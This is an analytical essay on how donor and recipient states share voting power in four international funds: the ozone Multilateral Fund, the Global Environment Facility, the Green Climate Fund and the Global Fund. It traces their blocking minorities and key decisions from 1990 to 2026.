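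## Equal numbers for rich and poor states: the environment and climate funds, 1990 to 2026

In 1990, developing states won half the seats on the board of a fund that rich states paid for. Rich states accepted this because they could not protect the ozone layer alone. Chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the layer wherever they escape. China and India had not joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits such chemicals, and their growing production could have cancelled out other countries' cuts. Both joined after rich states agreed to pay developing countries' costs of complying.

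In this fund and the two that followed it, the donors are the privileged members and the countries that receive grants are the excluded states.

### Seven and seven: the ozone fund

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of doing without ozone-depleting chemicals, such as the difference in price between a refrigerator factory that uses them and one that does not. *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit 2004) describes how donors wanted votes on the fund in proportion to money, as at the World Bank, while developing states wanted one vote per country, as in the United Nations.

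They settled on a committee of 14, with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. The committee tries to reach consensus first. If it cannot, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group of seven.

Two-thirds of 14 is a little over nine, so a decision needs ten votes and five refusals block it. Under that rule alone, the seven developing members could win over three donors and outvote the other four. But a decision also needs a majority in each group, so at least four donors and four developing members must agree. Four refusals in either group are therefore enough to block it.

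According to Jakobeit, the worries both sides had voiced became largely irrelevant once the committee started work, and it was still deciding by consensus in 2004. The fund's narrow task probably helped. Both sides had accepted that the chemicals had to be phased out, so they argued mainly about cost and timing.

### From a World Bank pilot to a new Council

Donors kept much more control over the next fund, the Global Environment Facility (GEF, here "the Facility"), at least at first. France proposed it in 1989, with German support, to pay for work on several global environmental problems. Jakobeit writes that developed countries saw quick action as a way to stay in charge. They finished negotiating within about a year, and the Facility began in 1991 as a three-year pilot with around $1 billion and almost no formal rules. The World Bank administered the money, coordinated the projects and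 chaired the participants' meetings.

Developing countries and environmental groups objected to the Bank's dominance. They gained some leverage in 1992, when governments signed conventions on climate change and biodiversity that both needed a body to channel money to poorer members. The governments accepted the Facility only on an interim basis and called for its restructuring. Capoor argued in *The global environmental fiasco* that if governments could not agree on an equitable framework and enough money, the conventions should look for other funding vehicles. Donors had reason to take this seriously, because the conventions' members might have set up a new fund with one vote per country.

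Negotiations began in late 1992. A meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, broke up in December 1993 with governments still divided over the seats and the chair. In March 1994, representatives of 73 states accepted a new charter in Geneva. GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011) lists governance that is "transparent and democratic in nature" as one aim of the change.

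Four months later, developing states accepted the new seabed rules, which took away much of their voting power. In both cases, the states whose cooperation was missing got better terms. The seabed authority lacked the countries with mining technology, while the Facility needed the countries that held most of the world's tropical forests and whose emissions would grow fastest.

### Who sits on the Council

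The Facility's Council has 32 members, each representing a constituency. Sixteen come from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Of the developing countries' seats, Africa has six, Asia and the Pacific six, and Latin America and the Caribbean four, according to *Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo 2009), an evaluation for the Facility's evaluation office.

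The two sides are equal only if the last two seats are counted with the donors. The countries in those seats can receive grants, and counting them as recipients gives recipients 18 seats and donors 14. But the Council elects a co-chair alternately from recipients and non-recipients, and for these elections the rules of procedure in GEF (2024) count the two seats with the donors, which gives each side 16.

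Constituencies differ greatly in size. In 2009 ten of them contained a single country. Most of these countries were large donors, and China and Iran were the only developing countries among them. The Caribbean constituency had 16 members and the Pacific one 14. Switzerland shared a seat with Central Asian recipients.

A state can join a constituency, or move to a different one, only if the members there agree and the Council then confirms the change. The members can refuse, as they can in the atomic agency's area groups. However, a state that cannot find a place may ask the Facility's chief executive to negotiate one, and the chief executive must tell the Council if the negotiation fails.

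Each constituency appoints its own Council member, normally for three years, and decides whether to rotate the post. If its governments cannot agree on a successor, the current member stays, so the country that holds the post can keep it by withholding its agreement.

The Council approves the Facility's policies, its administrative budget and its *work programme*, the list of projects that will receive money. It appoints the chief executive for a four-year term, renewable once, and can remove that person only for cause. Any member can propose an agenda item with 14 days' notice. But members have less say over a project after the Council has approved it in outline. They receive the final documents and have four weeks to send their concerns to the chief executive, who can still endorse the project.

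The Council must also follow the policies, priorities and eligibility rules that the members of each environmental convention set for that convention's share of the money. Developing states are a large majority in those conventions, which in principle gives them a second way to influence the Facility. This influence seems weak, since 83 percent of Pérez del Castillo's interviewees thought the conventions had little voice in the Facility's decisions.

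### Sixty percent of the states and sixty percent of the money

The Council is supposed to decide by consensus. If it cannot do so on a matter of substance, any member can require a formal vote. To pass, a proposal needs the support of states that together make up at least 60 percent of the participants and have supplied at least 60 percent of all contributions.

The first count treats every participant equally. There are 186 participants, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Eighth GEF Assembly and 71st Meeting of the GEF Council* (2026). A proposal needs 60 percent of them, or 111.6, so 112 must vote for it and 75 (186 − 112 + 1) can block it. Because the threshold is a share of all participants, whether or not they vote, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

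On the second count, donors that have supplied more than 40 percent of the money can block a proposal, however few they are.

So neither side can pass anything alone. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (2017) counted 39 countries that had ever contributed. If all 39 supported a proposal, they would easily meet the test on money but would still need 73 other participants. The other participants could meet the test on numbers without any donor, but not the test on money.

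Donors and recipients can both block decisions, but donors can organise a block more easily because a few large contributors can reach 40 percent of the money, while recipients have to assemble 75 governments. Even if all 54 African states refused together, they would be 21 short.

The second count covers everything a state has paid since the pilot phase, so a donor that stops contributing keeps the weight of its earlier payments, and voting strength changes slowly. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's figures for the eight funding rounds up to 2022 add up to about $30 billion. If new donors had supplied all of the roughly $4.5 billion pledged for the ninth round, they would account for only about 13 percent of all contributions.

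In a formal vote, a Council member can vote differently for each country in the constituency, and the record lists every country's vote. This gives small states a protection they lack at the IMF, where a director must cast the whole group's votes as a unit. Switzerland's representative could vote yes for Switzerland and no for a Central Asian partner, and the partner's no vote would count towards the 75.

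Blocking decisions by boycott would take fewer governments than blocking them by formal vote. The Council can meet only if two-thirds of its members (22 of 32) are present, so 11 absent members can prevent any decision. Either side has enough members to do this, though a boycott by recipients would delay their own grants.

### Consensus without a vote

The Facility's members have little experience of voting under these rules. Jakobeit found that the Council had held no formal vote between 1994 and 2004, and Pérez del Castillo reported the same in 2009. The 2017 evaluation still described decisions by consensus. At the Council's June 2026 meeting, members settled the disputed items in informal talks, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account mentions no vote.

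The procedure discourages voting. A member must first put the motion in writing, and the Council cannot vote on it until its next meeting. The next meeting after June 2026 is due to start in late January 2027, nearly eight months later. A single member that refuses to join a consensus can therefore delay a decision for months, even if it would lose the vote.

Urgent decisions go to members in writing between meetings, and here too one objection postpones the matter to the next meeting. Members have at least two weeks to respond, and silence counts as agreement, though two-thirds of the members must reply if money is involved. Any member can therefore delay a decision, but a representative of 16 governments may struggle to consult them all in two weeks. Some members told Pérez del Castillo that the staff were sending out more and more important decisions this way, without proper discussion.

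Sources differ on how much agreement counts as consensus. In a description of the Council published by GEF, the evaluation office says consensus means that no member objects. Pérez del Castillo found that the chairs judged when the Council had reached consensus, using a standard that could range from unanimity to a simple majority.

Jakobeit quotes Ngaire Woods, who expected the Council to rely on informal tallies of likely votes, as the IMF's board does. At the IMF these tallies mainly reflect money, but in the Facility a chair also has to consider the number of states, and cannot easily declare a consensus that most recipients oppose. Jakobeit therefore thinks the double majority affects decisions even when the Council doesn't hold a formal vote.

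Pérez del Castillo agreed that the double majority strengthens smaller members, but found that the donors' weighted votes still strongly influenced decisions even when no vote was held. His interviewees cited the Resource Allocation Framework, a formula for dividing grants among countries, which they said a minority of members had pushed through without proper debate. The double majority protects recipients only if they are willing to object, and governments waiting for a grant may be reluctant to do so.

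Members can sometimes win a delay without threatening a vote. In June 2026 the Council discussed a draft agreement with the new treaty on high-seas biodiversity. Many members wanted to approve the text as negotiated, while others wanted time for comments. After consulting overnight, the Council invited comments until the end of July. The staff had recommended this from the start, so the members who wanted more time only had to hold out for the existing proposal.

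### Voice inside the constituencies

Pérez del Castillo or his team interviewed 31 of the 32 Council members, four alternates, and officials from 30 countries that did not sit on the Council. They also sent a questionnaire to every member country, but only 11 percent replied, so he relied mainly on the interviews.

Seventy-six percent of interviewees considered the Council's composition geographically balanced, and 84 percent wanted no major change to its structure. But 74 percent of recipients were dissatisfied with how their own constituencies were composed or how they worked, rising to 87 percent among those without a seat on the Council.

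They complained that some groups were too large and had too little in common to agree on a position. Meetings were irregular, information did not reach everyone, and representatives neglected their partners' needs. Many constituencies left the seat permanently with their largest member, as some at the IMF do. The Facility gave each constituency $2,000 towards its meetings, but Pérez del Castillo reported that this was too little.

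His evidence comes from what officials said about their own representatives, and a government that failed to get its project funded might blame the representative unfairly. Still, the difference between countries on and off the Council suggests that the number of seats was not the main problem. Developing countries held half the seats, but one without its own seat could find that nobody on the Council had asked for its opinion.

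Pérez del Castillo recommended that every member of a constituency take an equal turn, regardless of its voting weight. He also suggested limiting how many countries one person could represent. The 2024 rules contain neither proposal, but they require whoever announces a new appointment to confirm that all the constituency's members have been consulted and that the constituency agrees.

Preparation is another difficulty. Jakobeit, who spoke to staff at the Facility and the World Bank, concluded that some developing countries' representatives lacked the technical knowledge or the interest to influence decisions. Those who did well had good support staff and prepared intensively. Members receive the papers four weeks before a regular meeting. In June 2026 the papers covered 16 projects in 19 countries, a budget, a new formula for dividing grants and a procedure for admitting new partner agencies.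 A donor with its own seat can hand these to a ministry, while the representative of a large constituency must also consult the other countries in it.

Equal turns would share out the seat more fairly, but they might also leave the constituency with a less experienced advocate.

The 2017 evaluation was more positive. Of the 82 people who answered its questions on governance, 73 percent agreed that the Facility was effectively governed and 77 percent that the Council was appropriately diverse. But these results are weak evidence of poor states' influence, because 25 of the survey's 113 respondents worked for the Facility's secretariat and only 12 said they were Council members.

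The same evaluation criticised the chief executive's role as chair of the Council, because all six comparable funds it examined had an independent chair. An amendment to the Facility's charter has since lengthened the elected co-chair's term from one meeting to a year, and the co-chair now helps lead policy discussions. The chief executive still leads discussions of the work programme and how to use the Facility's money. The co-chair cannot vote, but an alternate fills the seat of the co-chair's constituency for the year.

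### Where donors pledge the money

Every four years, donors negotiate how much to give the Facility and what it should do with the money. These *replenishment* talks take place outside the Council and end with a package of spending priorities, policies and pledges. Donors have already agreed to fund the package by the time the Council considers it.

Seventy-four percent of Pérez del Castillo's interviewees thought these talks largely influenced the strategic objectives and priorities the Council later adopted. Donors and recipients mostly saw this influence as inevitable. Donors would not pay without some control, and recipients seemed resigned to it and unwilling to challenge it openly. In 2009 the Council decided to admit four representatives of recipient countries and two of civil society to future talks.

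The 2017 evaluation found that the talks also weakened the environmental conventions. Convention representatives, usually from environment ministries, had less say than donor representatives, usually from finance or development ministries. Even when the conventions' members agreed on guidance by consensus, finance officials could still decide how much of it to fund.

Donors replied that the Council properly discussed their proposals rather than simply approving them. The June 2026 meeting partly supports both views. After 18 months of talks, the package for the ninth replenishment reached the Council on 31 May, the meeting's first day. Several members regretted that the total was smaller than before, but the Council endorsed the package, including the spending priorities and the draft resolution.

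Members also questioned the new formula for dividing grants, which gave more weight to a country's national income. Some worried that countries would lose money as they grew richer, even if they remained vulnerable to storms and drought. One pointed out that the formula gave about 43 percent of the money it covered to the least developed countries and small islands, although the agreed target was 35 percent. A staff member explained that the policy reflected the replenishment talks. The Council approved the policy after adding a note that the 43 percent figure was preliminary.

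Members changed more on other subjects. They had the staff rewrite the criteria for admitting new agencies and ordered them to find substantial savings on travel. The Council therefore has real influence over how the Facility works, but much less over the main priorities and none over how much donors give.

A blocking minority is of little use to recipients here because blocking a package would lose them the grants they were trying to improve. If 75 participants rejected a replenishment package, the Facility would have no agreed plan for the new money, and donors could spend it elsewhere. Donors would see less progress on environmental problems that they share, but they could still pay for projects through their own aid agencies.

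### The 2026 replenishment and Assembly

The initial pledges came to $3.9 billion for the four years from July 2026, down 26 percent from $5.3 billion in the previous round. GEF's *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature* put the total at close to $4.4 billion after new pledges from Spain and Uzbekistan. Pledges from Denmark and South Korea at COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference, then brought the total to more than $4.5 billion, according to GEF. That is still about 15 percent below the previous round.

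Uzbekistan had announced at the Facility's Assembly, which it hosted in Samarkand that June, that it would become a donor (Paul, 2026, *At GEF's Eighth Assembly, Uzbekistan Signals New Role as Donor*). Other recipients, including Pakistan and Côte d'Ivoire, had contributed before. A recipient that contributes gains weight on the second count, but past contributions are so large that a modest pledge hardly changes the result of a vote. A new working group on the Facility's structure, oversight and donor base may look for other ways to attract contributors.

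All 186 participants belong to the Assembly, which meets every four years. Both evaluations found its work largely ceremonial. At its Samarkand meeting, ministers held round tables on private finance, science and other themes, and the closing session took note of three reports.

The Assembly's most important power is to amend the charter, including the voting rule. It can do so only on the Council's recommendation and by consensus, so any participant can block a change. The governing bodies of the World Bank and two UN agencies must then adopt the amendment. Recipients that wanted to weaken the money test would therefore need the approval of the Bank's board, where votes depend largely on shareholding.

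### Twelve and twelve: the Green Climate Fund

Developing states got rid of the money test altogether in the Green Climate Fund, which governments agreed to create at the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún. Its Board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones, with a co-chair from each side. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have three seats each. The least developed countries, small island states and other developing countries have one seat per group.

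The fund's 2011 charter required the Board to decide by consensus and to develop a procedure for when consensus failed. The Board did not agree on a procedure for eight years, so any one of its 24 members could veto a decision during that time. In the Facility, an objector can only delay a decision until the other members call a vote.

The risks became obvious at the Board's meeting in Songdo, South Korea, in July 2018. Members spent much of the first two days arguing over the agenda. They approved none of the 11 projects before them, worth nearly $1 billion, and the fund's executive director resigned as the meeting ended. The Board approved 19 projects worth about $1 billion in October, about three months later. Equal seats had let either side block decisions, but the delay held up grants that only the poor states needed.

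In July 2019 the Board finally adopted a voting rule. When members have exhausted all efforts at consensus, a decision passes if at least four-fifths of those present and voting support it, unless four or more developed-country members or four or more developing-country members vote against it.

If all 24 members vote, four-fifths is 19.2, so a decision needs 20 votes and any five votes against block it. Four votes against also block it if they all come from donors or all come from recipients. If two donors and two recipients object, the decision passes by 20 votes to four.

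| Fund | Who votes | Rule if consensus fails | Refusals that block if all vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund | 7 developed, 7 developing | Two-thirds, with a majority in each group | 5 in total, or 4 in one group |
| Global Environment Facility | 186 participants, through 32 Council members | 60% of participants and 60% of contributions | 75 participants, or donors with more than 40% of contributions |
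| Green Climate Fund | 12 developed, 12 developing | Four-fifths, with fewer than 4 against in each group | 5 in total, or 4 in one group |

Four refusals from one side can block a decision in both the ozone fund and the Green Climate Fund, but four is a majority of the seven members on each side of the ozone fund and only a third of the 12 on each side of the climate fund. A climate fund decision can therefore fail even if two-thirds of each side supports it. This protects minorities within each side as well as the sides themselves. For example, Africa's three members and the representative of the least developed countries could block a decision that the other eight developing members wanted.

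The rule took away each member's veto. Before 2019, a small island state's representative could block any decision alone, but now needs three allies among the developing members to do so. A large donor likewise needs three allies among the developed members.

A large donor can still withhold its money. In 2014 the United States pledged $3 billion to the fund, out of about $10 billion from all donors. It had paid $1 billion when President Trump stopped further payments in 2017. President Biden's administration paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged $3 billion more. In February 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the $4 billion still unpaid, and in January 2026 it announced that the United States was leaving the fund and giving up its Board seat.

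No vote on the Board could have prevented this. If the American seat stayed empty, a decision would need 19 of the remaining 23 votes, and four refusals from either the donors or the developing members would still block it. The developing members would have 12 votes to the donors' 11, but the Board would have $4 billion less to allocate because the United States had not delivered all it promised.

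## Equal blocking power for donors and recipients: the Global Fund, 2002 to 2026

Only governments vote on the boards of the ozone, environment and climate funds. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which began work in 2002, also gives votes to charities, businesses, foundations and people affected by the three diseases. Recipients and their allies have half the votes, and four of them can block almost any decision.

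The Global Fund pays for medicines, tests, mosquito nets and the health services that deliver them, while ministries, charities and other organisations in each country do the work. *Ten Questions Shaping the Global Fund's Future* (Ratevosian, 2026) reports that in 2025 programmes in countries where the Fund invests supported 26.9 million people on HIV treatment and distributed 196 million mosquito nets. The Board calls the members on the receiving side *implementers*. In this case, the implementer governments are the excluded states and the donor governments are the privileged members.

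### Why charities and patients have votes

Rivers (2014) explains in *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* that the rule requiring two-thirds support on each side of the Board was at first needed to get everyone to accept the principle that rich governments must not push through whatever they want. Rivers founded Aidspan, a Nairobi charity that monitors the Global Fund. He attended the Fund's Board meetings for a decade and interviewed more than two dozen people for this study.

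Equality between governments would not have been enough to represent patients. In many countries, HIV spreads fastest among people the law treats as criminals, such as drug users, sex workers and men who have sex with men. A health minister whose government prosecutes these people is unlikely to argue for clinics that serve them. Charities also run many of the programmes, so they know where supplies run out and who is turned away from clinics.

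### Twenty votes and eight other seats

The Global Fund's bylaws, last amended in May 2022, create 28 board seats (Global Fund, 2022). The Fund's *Board* page names the constituencies that hold them.

| Group | Seats | Constituencies |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 8 | United States; Britain; France; Germany; Japan and South Korea; Canada, Switzerland and Australia; European Commission with Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain; "Point Seven", which includes Sweden and Denmark |
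| Others who vote with the donors | 2 | Private sector; private foundations |
| Implementing governments, by region | 7 | Eastern and Southern Africa; West and Central Africa; Eastern Mediterranean; Eastern Europe and Central Asia; Latin America and Caribbean; South East Asia; Western Pacific |
| Civil society, voting with the implementers | 3 | Developing-country charities; developed-country charities; Communities, for people living with or affected by the diseases |
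| Members without a vote | 8 | Chair; Vice-Chair; Executive Director; World Health Organization; UNAIDS; World Bank; Partners, for other health bodies; smaller public donors |

Each of the 20 voting members has one vote, however many countries or organisations it represents. Nigeria's health minister, who represents all of West and Central Africa, has the same voting power as the French ambassador, who represents France. Regions do not have to send an official. In late 2026 an independent consultant represented Latin America and the Caribbean, and the health programme manager of a theatre company represented the Western Pacific.

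Most board members without a vote can still speak at meetings. Rivers wanted to take that right away from four of them, including the World Health Organization, because the meetings had become unwieldy.

The Chair and Vice-Chair have more power than that, although they don't vote either. Between meetings they can take urgent decisions together, and if they disagree, the Chair decides. The two posts alternate between the donor and implementer sides every three years. In 2026 the donor members of a Global Fund nomination committee shortlisted candidates for Chair, and its implementer members shortlisted candidates for Vice-Chair. Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, became Chair that October. She is supposed to act in a personal capacity, but the side that picks the Chair still chooses who settles disagreements over urgent decisions.

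Smaller donors, whose seat lets them comment but not vote, can later join a voting constituency. The Global Fund created the comment-only seat in 2017 for governments that had pledged at least $10 million but belonged to no voting constituency (Global Fund, 2017). The Board also asked the donor group for a process to admit a new donor to a voting constituency once it had given enough in two successive funding rounds. South Korea became a voting donor after the February 2026 meeting and now shares Japan's seat, so the donors admitted a new member without needing an eleventh vote.

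### Seven to pass, four to block

The Board tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion then needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. Two-thirds of ten is a little under seven, so seven members of each group must agree:

blocking minority in a group = 10 − 7 + 1 = 4

Four members out of 20 can therefore stop a decision that the other 16 want. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote, because the rule counts everyone present, not just those who vote yes or no.

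The seven regional seats and the three civil-society seats have very different powers within the implementer group.

| Members voting together | Votes | Can they block? | Can they pass a motion for the implementer group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven regional seats | 7 | Yes, with three to spare | Yes, with none to spare |
| Three civil-society seats | 3 | No, one short | No |
| Two sub-Saharan African seats | 2 | No, two short | No |
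| Two sub-Saharan African and three civil-society seats | 5 | Yes | No |

If all seven regional seats agree with the donors, they can pass a decision over the objections of the three civil-society seats, which represent charities and patients. If one regional seat dissents, the other six need at least one civil-society vote. The civil-society seats need one government to join them to block a decision, unless attendance is low. If two regional members are absent, eight implementers remain and six must agree, so the three civil-society seats can block a decision alone.

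At the Global Fund, unlike at the Global Environment Facility, a boycott is harder to organise than a blocking vote. The Board can meet as long as six members of each group are present, so five members of one group would have to stay away to prevent a meeting.

Between meetings, the Board can also decide by email, and a motion passes unless four members of either group object. The bylaws make an exception for a motion *not* to fund something, which passes unless four members of *each* group object. Even if all ten implementers objected, such a motion would pass unless four members of the donor group objected too. Because the default is not to fund, implementers can block spending but cannot force it.

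Rivers recommended replacing the group vote with a two-thirds majority of the whole Board. He thought everybody now accepted the principle behind the group vote, and he found no rule as restrictive in six comparable organisations. A motion would then need 14 of the 20 votes, so seven refusals would block it. The seven regional seats could still block a motion if all of them refused, but the ten members of the donor group would need only four implementers to pass one, instead of seven.

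The Board has kept the group vote. It amends its bylaws by the same rule, so four implementers or four donors can protect their veto by voting against its removal.

### Choosing an executive director, 2006 and 2026

The clearest deadlock came in 2006, when the board could not agree on a successor to the Fund's first executive director. Rivers, in *Board Plans Special Meeting After Failing to Choose an Executive Director*, describes more than twenty hours of discussion over four days in Guatemala. The leading candidates were Michel Kazatchkine, a French ambassador, and Michel Sidibé, a UN official from Mali.

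Members could support both Kazatchkine and Sidibé. Kazatchkine had all or nearly all of the donor group and about half of the recipients, and Sidibé had the reverse. Each had the backing of more than two-thirds of the whole Board, but neither could get seven votes in both groups, because about half of each group held out for its favourite.

Despite the deadlock, the Board approved $604 million in new grants at the same meeting (Global Fund, 2006). According to Aidspan, it then set up a new nomination committee with four members from each side and chose Kazatchkine at a special meeting in February 2007. Implementers who opposed Kazatchkine, the donors' favourite, had delayed his appointment by about three months, while the donor group's refusals kept Sidibé from getting the job.

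The Center for Global Development blog post *Global Fund Delays Leader Choice* (2006) blamed the delay on the Board's unusual structure, its emphasis on consensus, and its wish to give the new director a strong mandate. That wish was reasonable, because a director whom half the recipients had rejected would have had trouble asking their governments for difficult reforms.

The Board has since adopted a way to break a deadlock. In the procedure that the Global Fund (2026) circulated for its latest search, members award points to the finalists in successive rounds, and the finalist with the fewest points drops out each time. Members then vote yes or no on the remaining finalist. If that vote fails, the threshold for approval falls in steps. The figures below assume that all 20 members vote.

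| Step | Votes needed | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 7 in each group | 4 in one group |
| First fallback | 14 in total, with 6 in each group | 7 in total, or 5 in one group |
| Second fallback | 14 in total | 7 in total |
| Third fallback | 11 in total | 10 in total |

For this one decision, the implementers' veto has become a power to delay. All ten implementers together can still block a candidate at the last step, but if one defects, the donors win. The donors' veto is limited in the same way. Under these rules, the 2006 contest would probably have ended at the second fallback, and whichever man was ahead would have won, since each had about 15 supporters.

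In October 2026 the Board chose Mark Dybul, an American who had led the Global Fund from 2013 to 2017. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*, cites sources who say he has strong backing from the US administration. The ballots are secret, so there is no public record of how implementers voted.

Some critics worried more about what happened before the vote. Ince (2026), in *Equal Votes, Unequal Voice?*, noted that a nomination committee draws up the shortlist and that every candidate named publicly by late September was American. The final list was more varied. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Leadership Shortlist Unveiled Amid Donor Friction And Push For Reform*, names two Americans, a Dutch-Indonesian charity executive, a Swiss executive from the drug company Novartis, and the Tanzanian diplomat Joyce Msuya. Implementers therefore formally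 had a real choice. Still, several senior health officials had told Sassmannshausen weeks earlier that Dybul was the most likely winner, and a government that hopes to keep American funding has a reason to vote for a candidate the US government favors.

### One representative for two dozen governments

The two sub-Saharan African seats now represent 46 countries, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *Africa’s Voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting*. For the first decade, countries took turns in alphabetical order.

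The two constituencies concluded that they had very little influence on the Board and blamed this partly on their own system. Aidspan reports that about 60 people from 30 African countries met in Johannesburg and agreed to change it. Rotation had produced representatives who could not take a meaningful part in the Board's discussions, and news of the Board's work often did not reach the countries they represented. Governments have a strong incentive to blame donors for their lack of influence, so this self-criticism is fairly convincing.

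Under the new system, governments nominate candidates, a panel screens them for competence, and the countries in the constituency vote. The Board member and the alternate must come from different parts of the region. Each country names a contact who relays information and comments, and the constituency consults its countries before every Board and committee meeting. Representatives serve two years and must then sit out a term, so turnover remains high. To preserve some experience, the constituencies set up a shared office, now the African Constituency Bureau, which serves both seats.

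Such an office matters because delegations have a lot to do before a meeting. They receive 20 to 30 documents and presentations in the preceding weeks, according to a guide from the Global Fund Advocates Network (GFAN, 2025). They circulate short written positions a few days before the meeting and negotiate changes to the draft decisions in private. The papers become public only afterwards. As at the Global Environment Facility, a representative of many governments may struggle to consult them all in time, and a region that settles its position late may miss the stage when the texts are easiest to change.

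Even a good speaker can struggle to be heard in Board meetings. Rivers counted as many as 150 people in the room, and members often waited half an hour or more to speak, by which time the discussion had moved on. *Where representation matters, we should stand!* (Nyobe, 2025) adds language barriers to the difficulties on the Board's ethics committee. A July 2026 report to the Board from its leaders, published by the Global Fund, also lists resource constraints on constituencies among the pressures on its governance.

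The three civil-society delegations have fewer governments to consult, but their members are scattered across the world. They meet before each Board meeting, separately and together, to agree on what to raise and who should raise it. They then look for support among donors and implementing governments, because their three votes are not enough to block a decision.

### The third African seat

African governments have tried to get another vote on the Global Fund's Board. Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues (2025) calculate in *It is time to increase Africa's governmental representation on the governing board* that the two African constituencies account for 71 percent of the Fund's country allocations and 95 percent of the world's malaria deaths, but only 10 percent of the Board's votes. The idea of adding a vote came up in 2014, but members quickly dropped it after asking the African constituencies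 for a better case. It came up again between October 2023 and July 2024 but never reached the Board's formal agenda.

Civil-society members joined donors in opposing another African vote. They worried about the Board's "balance" and told the African constituencies to make better use of the seats they had. Nalugala and colleagues suspect that donors want to control the money and the agenda, and that international charities want a say in who receives the money. Ministries and charities do compete for the same grants, and only 57 percent of the African money for 2023 to 2025 went through public financial systems. But *It is time to increase* is advocacy, and some opponents may have sincerely believed that better preparation would help Africa more than another vote.

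An eleventh member in the implementer group would do little to upset the balance on the board. Eight members of the group would have to agree to a decision, and four could still block it, as they can now. Donors would keep the same blocking power because the groups vote separately. Civil society would still be one vote short of a block. The main change is that African members, with three seats, would need one ally to block a decision instead of two.

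Donors would lose their blocking power at one point, the last step in choosing an executive director. There, 11 of 21 votes would be enough, so a united implementer group could appoint its own candidate. The Board could have prevented this by adjusting that fallback rule.

The group vote also protects the existing distribution of seats. Adding a seat requires amending the bylaws, and four donors can block an amendment. So can three charities and one government voting together. The African members, with two votes, could not threaten to block another decision in return without two allies.

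### The cancelled round of 2011

Equal votes did little to help recipients when the Global Fund ran short of money. In November 2011, the Board met in Accra and cancelled its eleventh round of grants while countries were preparing their applications. Donors had pledged less than the Fund needed, and some, including Germany, had suspended payments that year after press reports about stolen grant money. The Board replaced the round with a smaller temporary scheme to keep essential services running, with no money for expansion until 2014.

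Implementers had more than enough votes to refuse. But the Global Fund can commit only money it has or can firmly expect, so a refusal would have kept the round formally open with almost nothing to distribute. It might also have delayed the temporary scheme, on which patients already in treatment depended. Implementers had real bargaining power only over the design of that scheme, because donors needed seven of them to approve it.

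### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Board did not vote on the main cut, which shrank grants that countries were already spending. The United States had not paid the last part of its pledge, and its own health programmes in many of the same countries had collapsed. GFAN's *Global Fund 53rd Board Meeting* (2025) describes a meeting that May at which members discussed much of this in closed session, then gave the staff "guidance" on how to make the cut.

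The staff presented four options: rerun the formula that divides money among countries, cut every grant by the same percentage, start again from a list of priorities, or take the same percentage of each country's unspent money. They preferred the last. Some members objected that it would punish countries for sensible planning, since many tuberculosis programmes had scheduled their purchases for the second and third years. The staff kept the method but promised to adjust the results for each country's circumstances. The cuts came to $1.4 billion, according to the Global Fund's *Report of the 54th Board Meeting* (2026).

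The group vote could not protect implementers here because there was no motion to vote on. Implementers may not have wanted a vote. GFAN reports broad agreement in the open sessions, and a formal dispute would have taken weeks, during which countries were still spending money that might never arrive. As in 2011, delaying the decision would have hurt the countries that delayed it. Members could only comment, and their comments apparently led the staff to apply the formula with some flexibility.

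The next round of pledges brought $12.64 billion against a target of $18 billion. At the February 2026 meeting, members learned that this left $10.78 billion for country grants from 2027 to 2029, 9.3 percent less than after the cuts of 2025. The staff shifted some of the loss away from the poorest and least stable countries, and about 1 percent of the money went to the worst gaps in malaria programmes. Several constituencies warned against abrupt reductions. Under the plans reported after the July meeting, 61 disease programmes in 35 countries would move off grants altogether (Global Fund, 2026).

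Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting* (2026) attributes the pace of these changes to shrinking aid and "the weight of the United States", and warns that the risk is shifting to African countries. Yet the United States, the largest donor, does not win every vote. *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* (Kamgain, 2026) cites well-placed sources who say that the United States did not support the February decision on catalytic investments, which fund priorities outside the ordinary country grants. The decision passed anyway, because blocking it would have taken three more refusals in the donor group.

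The Board's structure may change. The Board discussed "governance effectiveness" in July 2026, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). A Global Fund paper from February also records suggestions that members stop treating the Chair and Vice-Chair as "donor" and "implementer" posts. Playing down the two sides might make meetings friendlier, but if it led the Board to drop the group vote, implementers would lose their strongest protection.

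### Whether a veto over spending is worth having

No Board vote can force a donor to pledge money, so a sceptic could say that this blocking power matters little. The record supports that view on the amount of money. Implementers could not prevent the shortfalls of 2011, 2025 or 2026, and donors decide what to give outside the Board, as they do at the Global Environment Facility.

The usual reply is that the veto stops donors from imposing terms on the money they give. Donors need the votes of seven implementers to change who is eligible, how the formula divides the money, or what a programme must do to qualify. Rivers reports that delegations have sometimes threatened to organise a blocking minority, in committees as well as on the full Board, and that this irritated other members. Such threats are hard to trace. If a donor softens a proposal in a private meeting because four implementers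 have said they will refuse it, only the unanimous decision appears in the public record. The small number of recorded vetoes is therefore poor evidence that implementers have no influence, though it does not prove that they have much.

The reply works better for money the Global Fund already holds than for money it still hopes to receive. A donor that dislikes the Board's terms can attach its own conditions to its next contribution. Earmarked money and catalytic investments for 2027 to 2029 total 29.7 percent more than was originally planned for the previous three years, while the amount for ordinary country grants has fallen. In October 2026 the Global Fund (2026) approved a new malaria scheme to attract more contributions restricted to a specified purpose. Four implementers could have blocked the scheme, but only by turning down extra money for a disease that kills mainly Africans.

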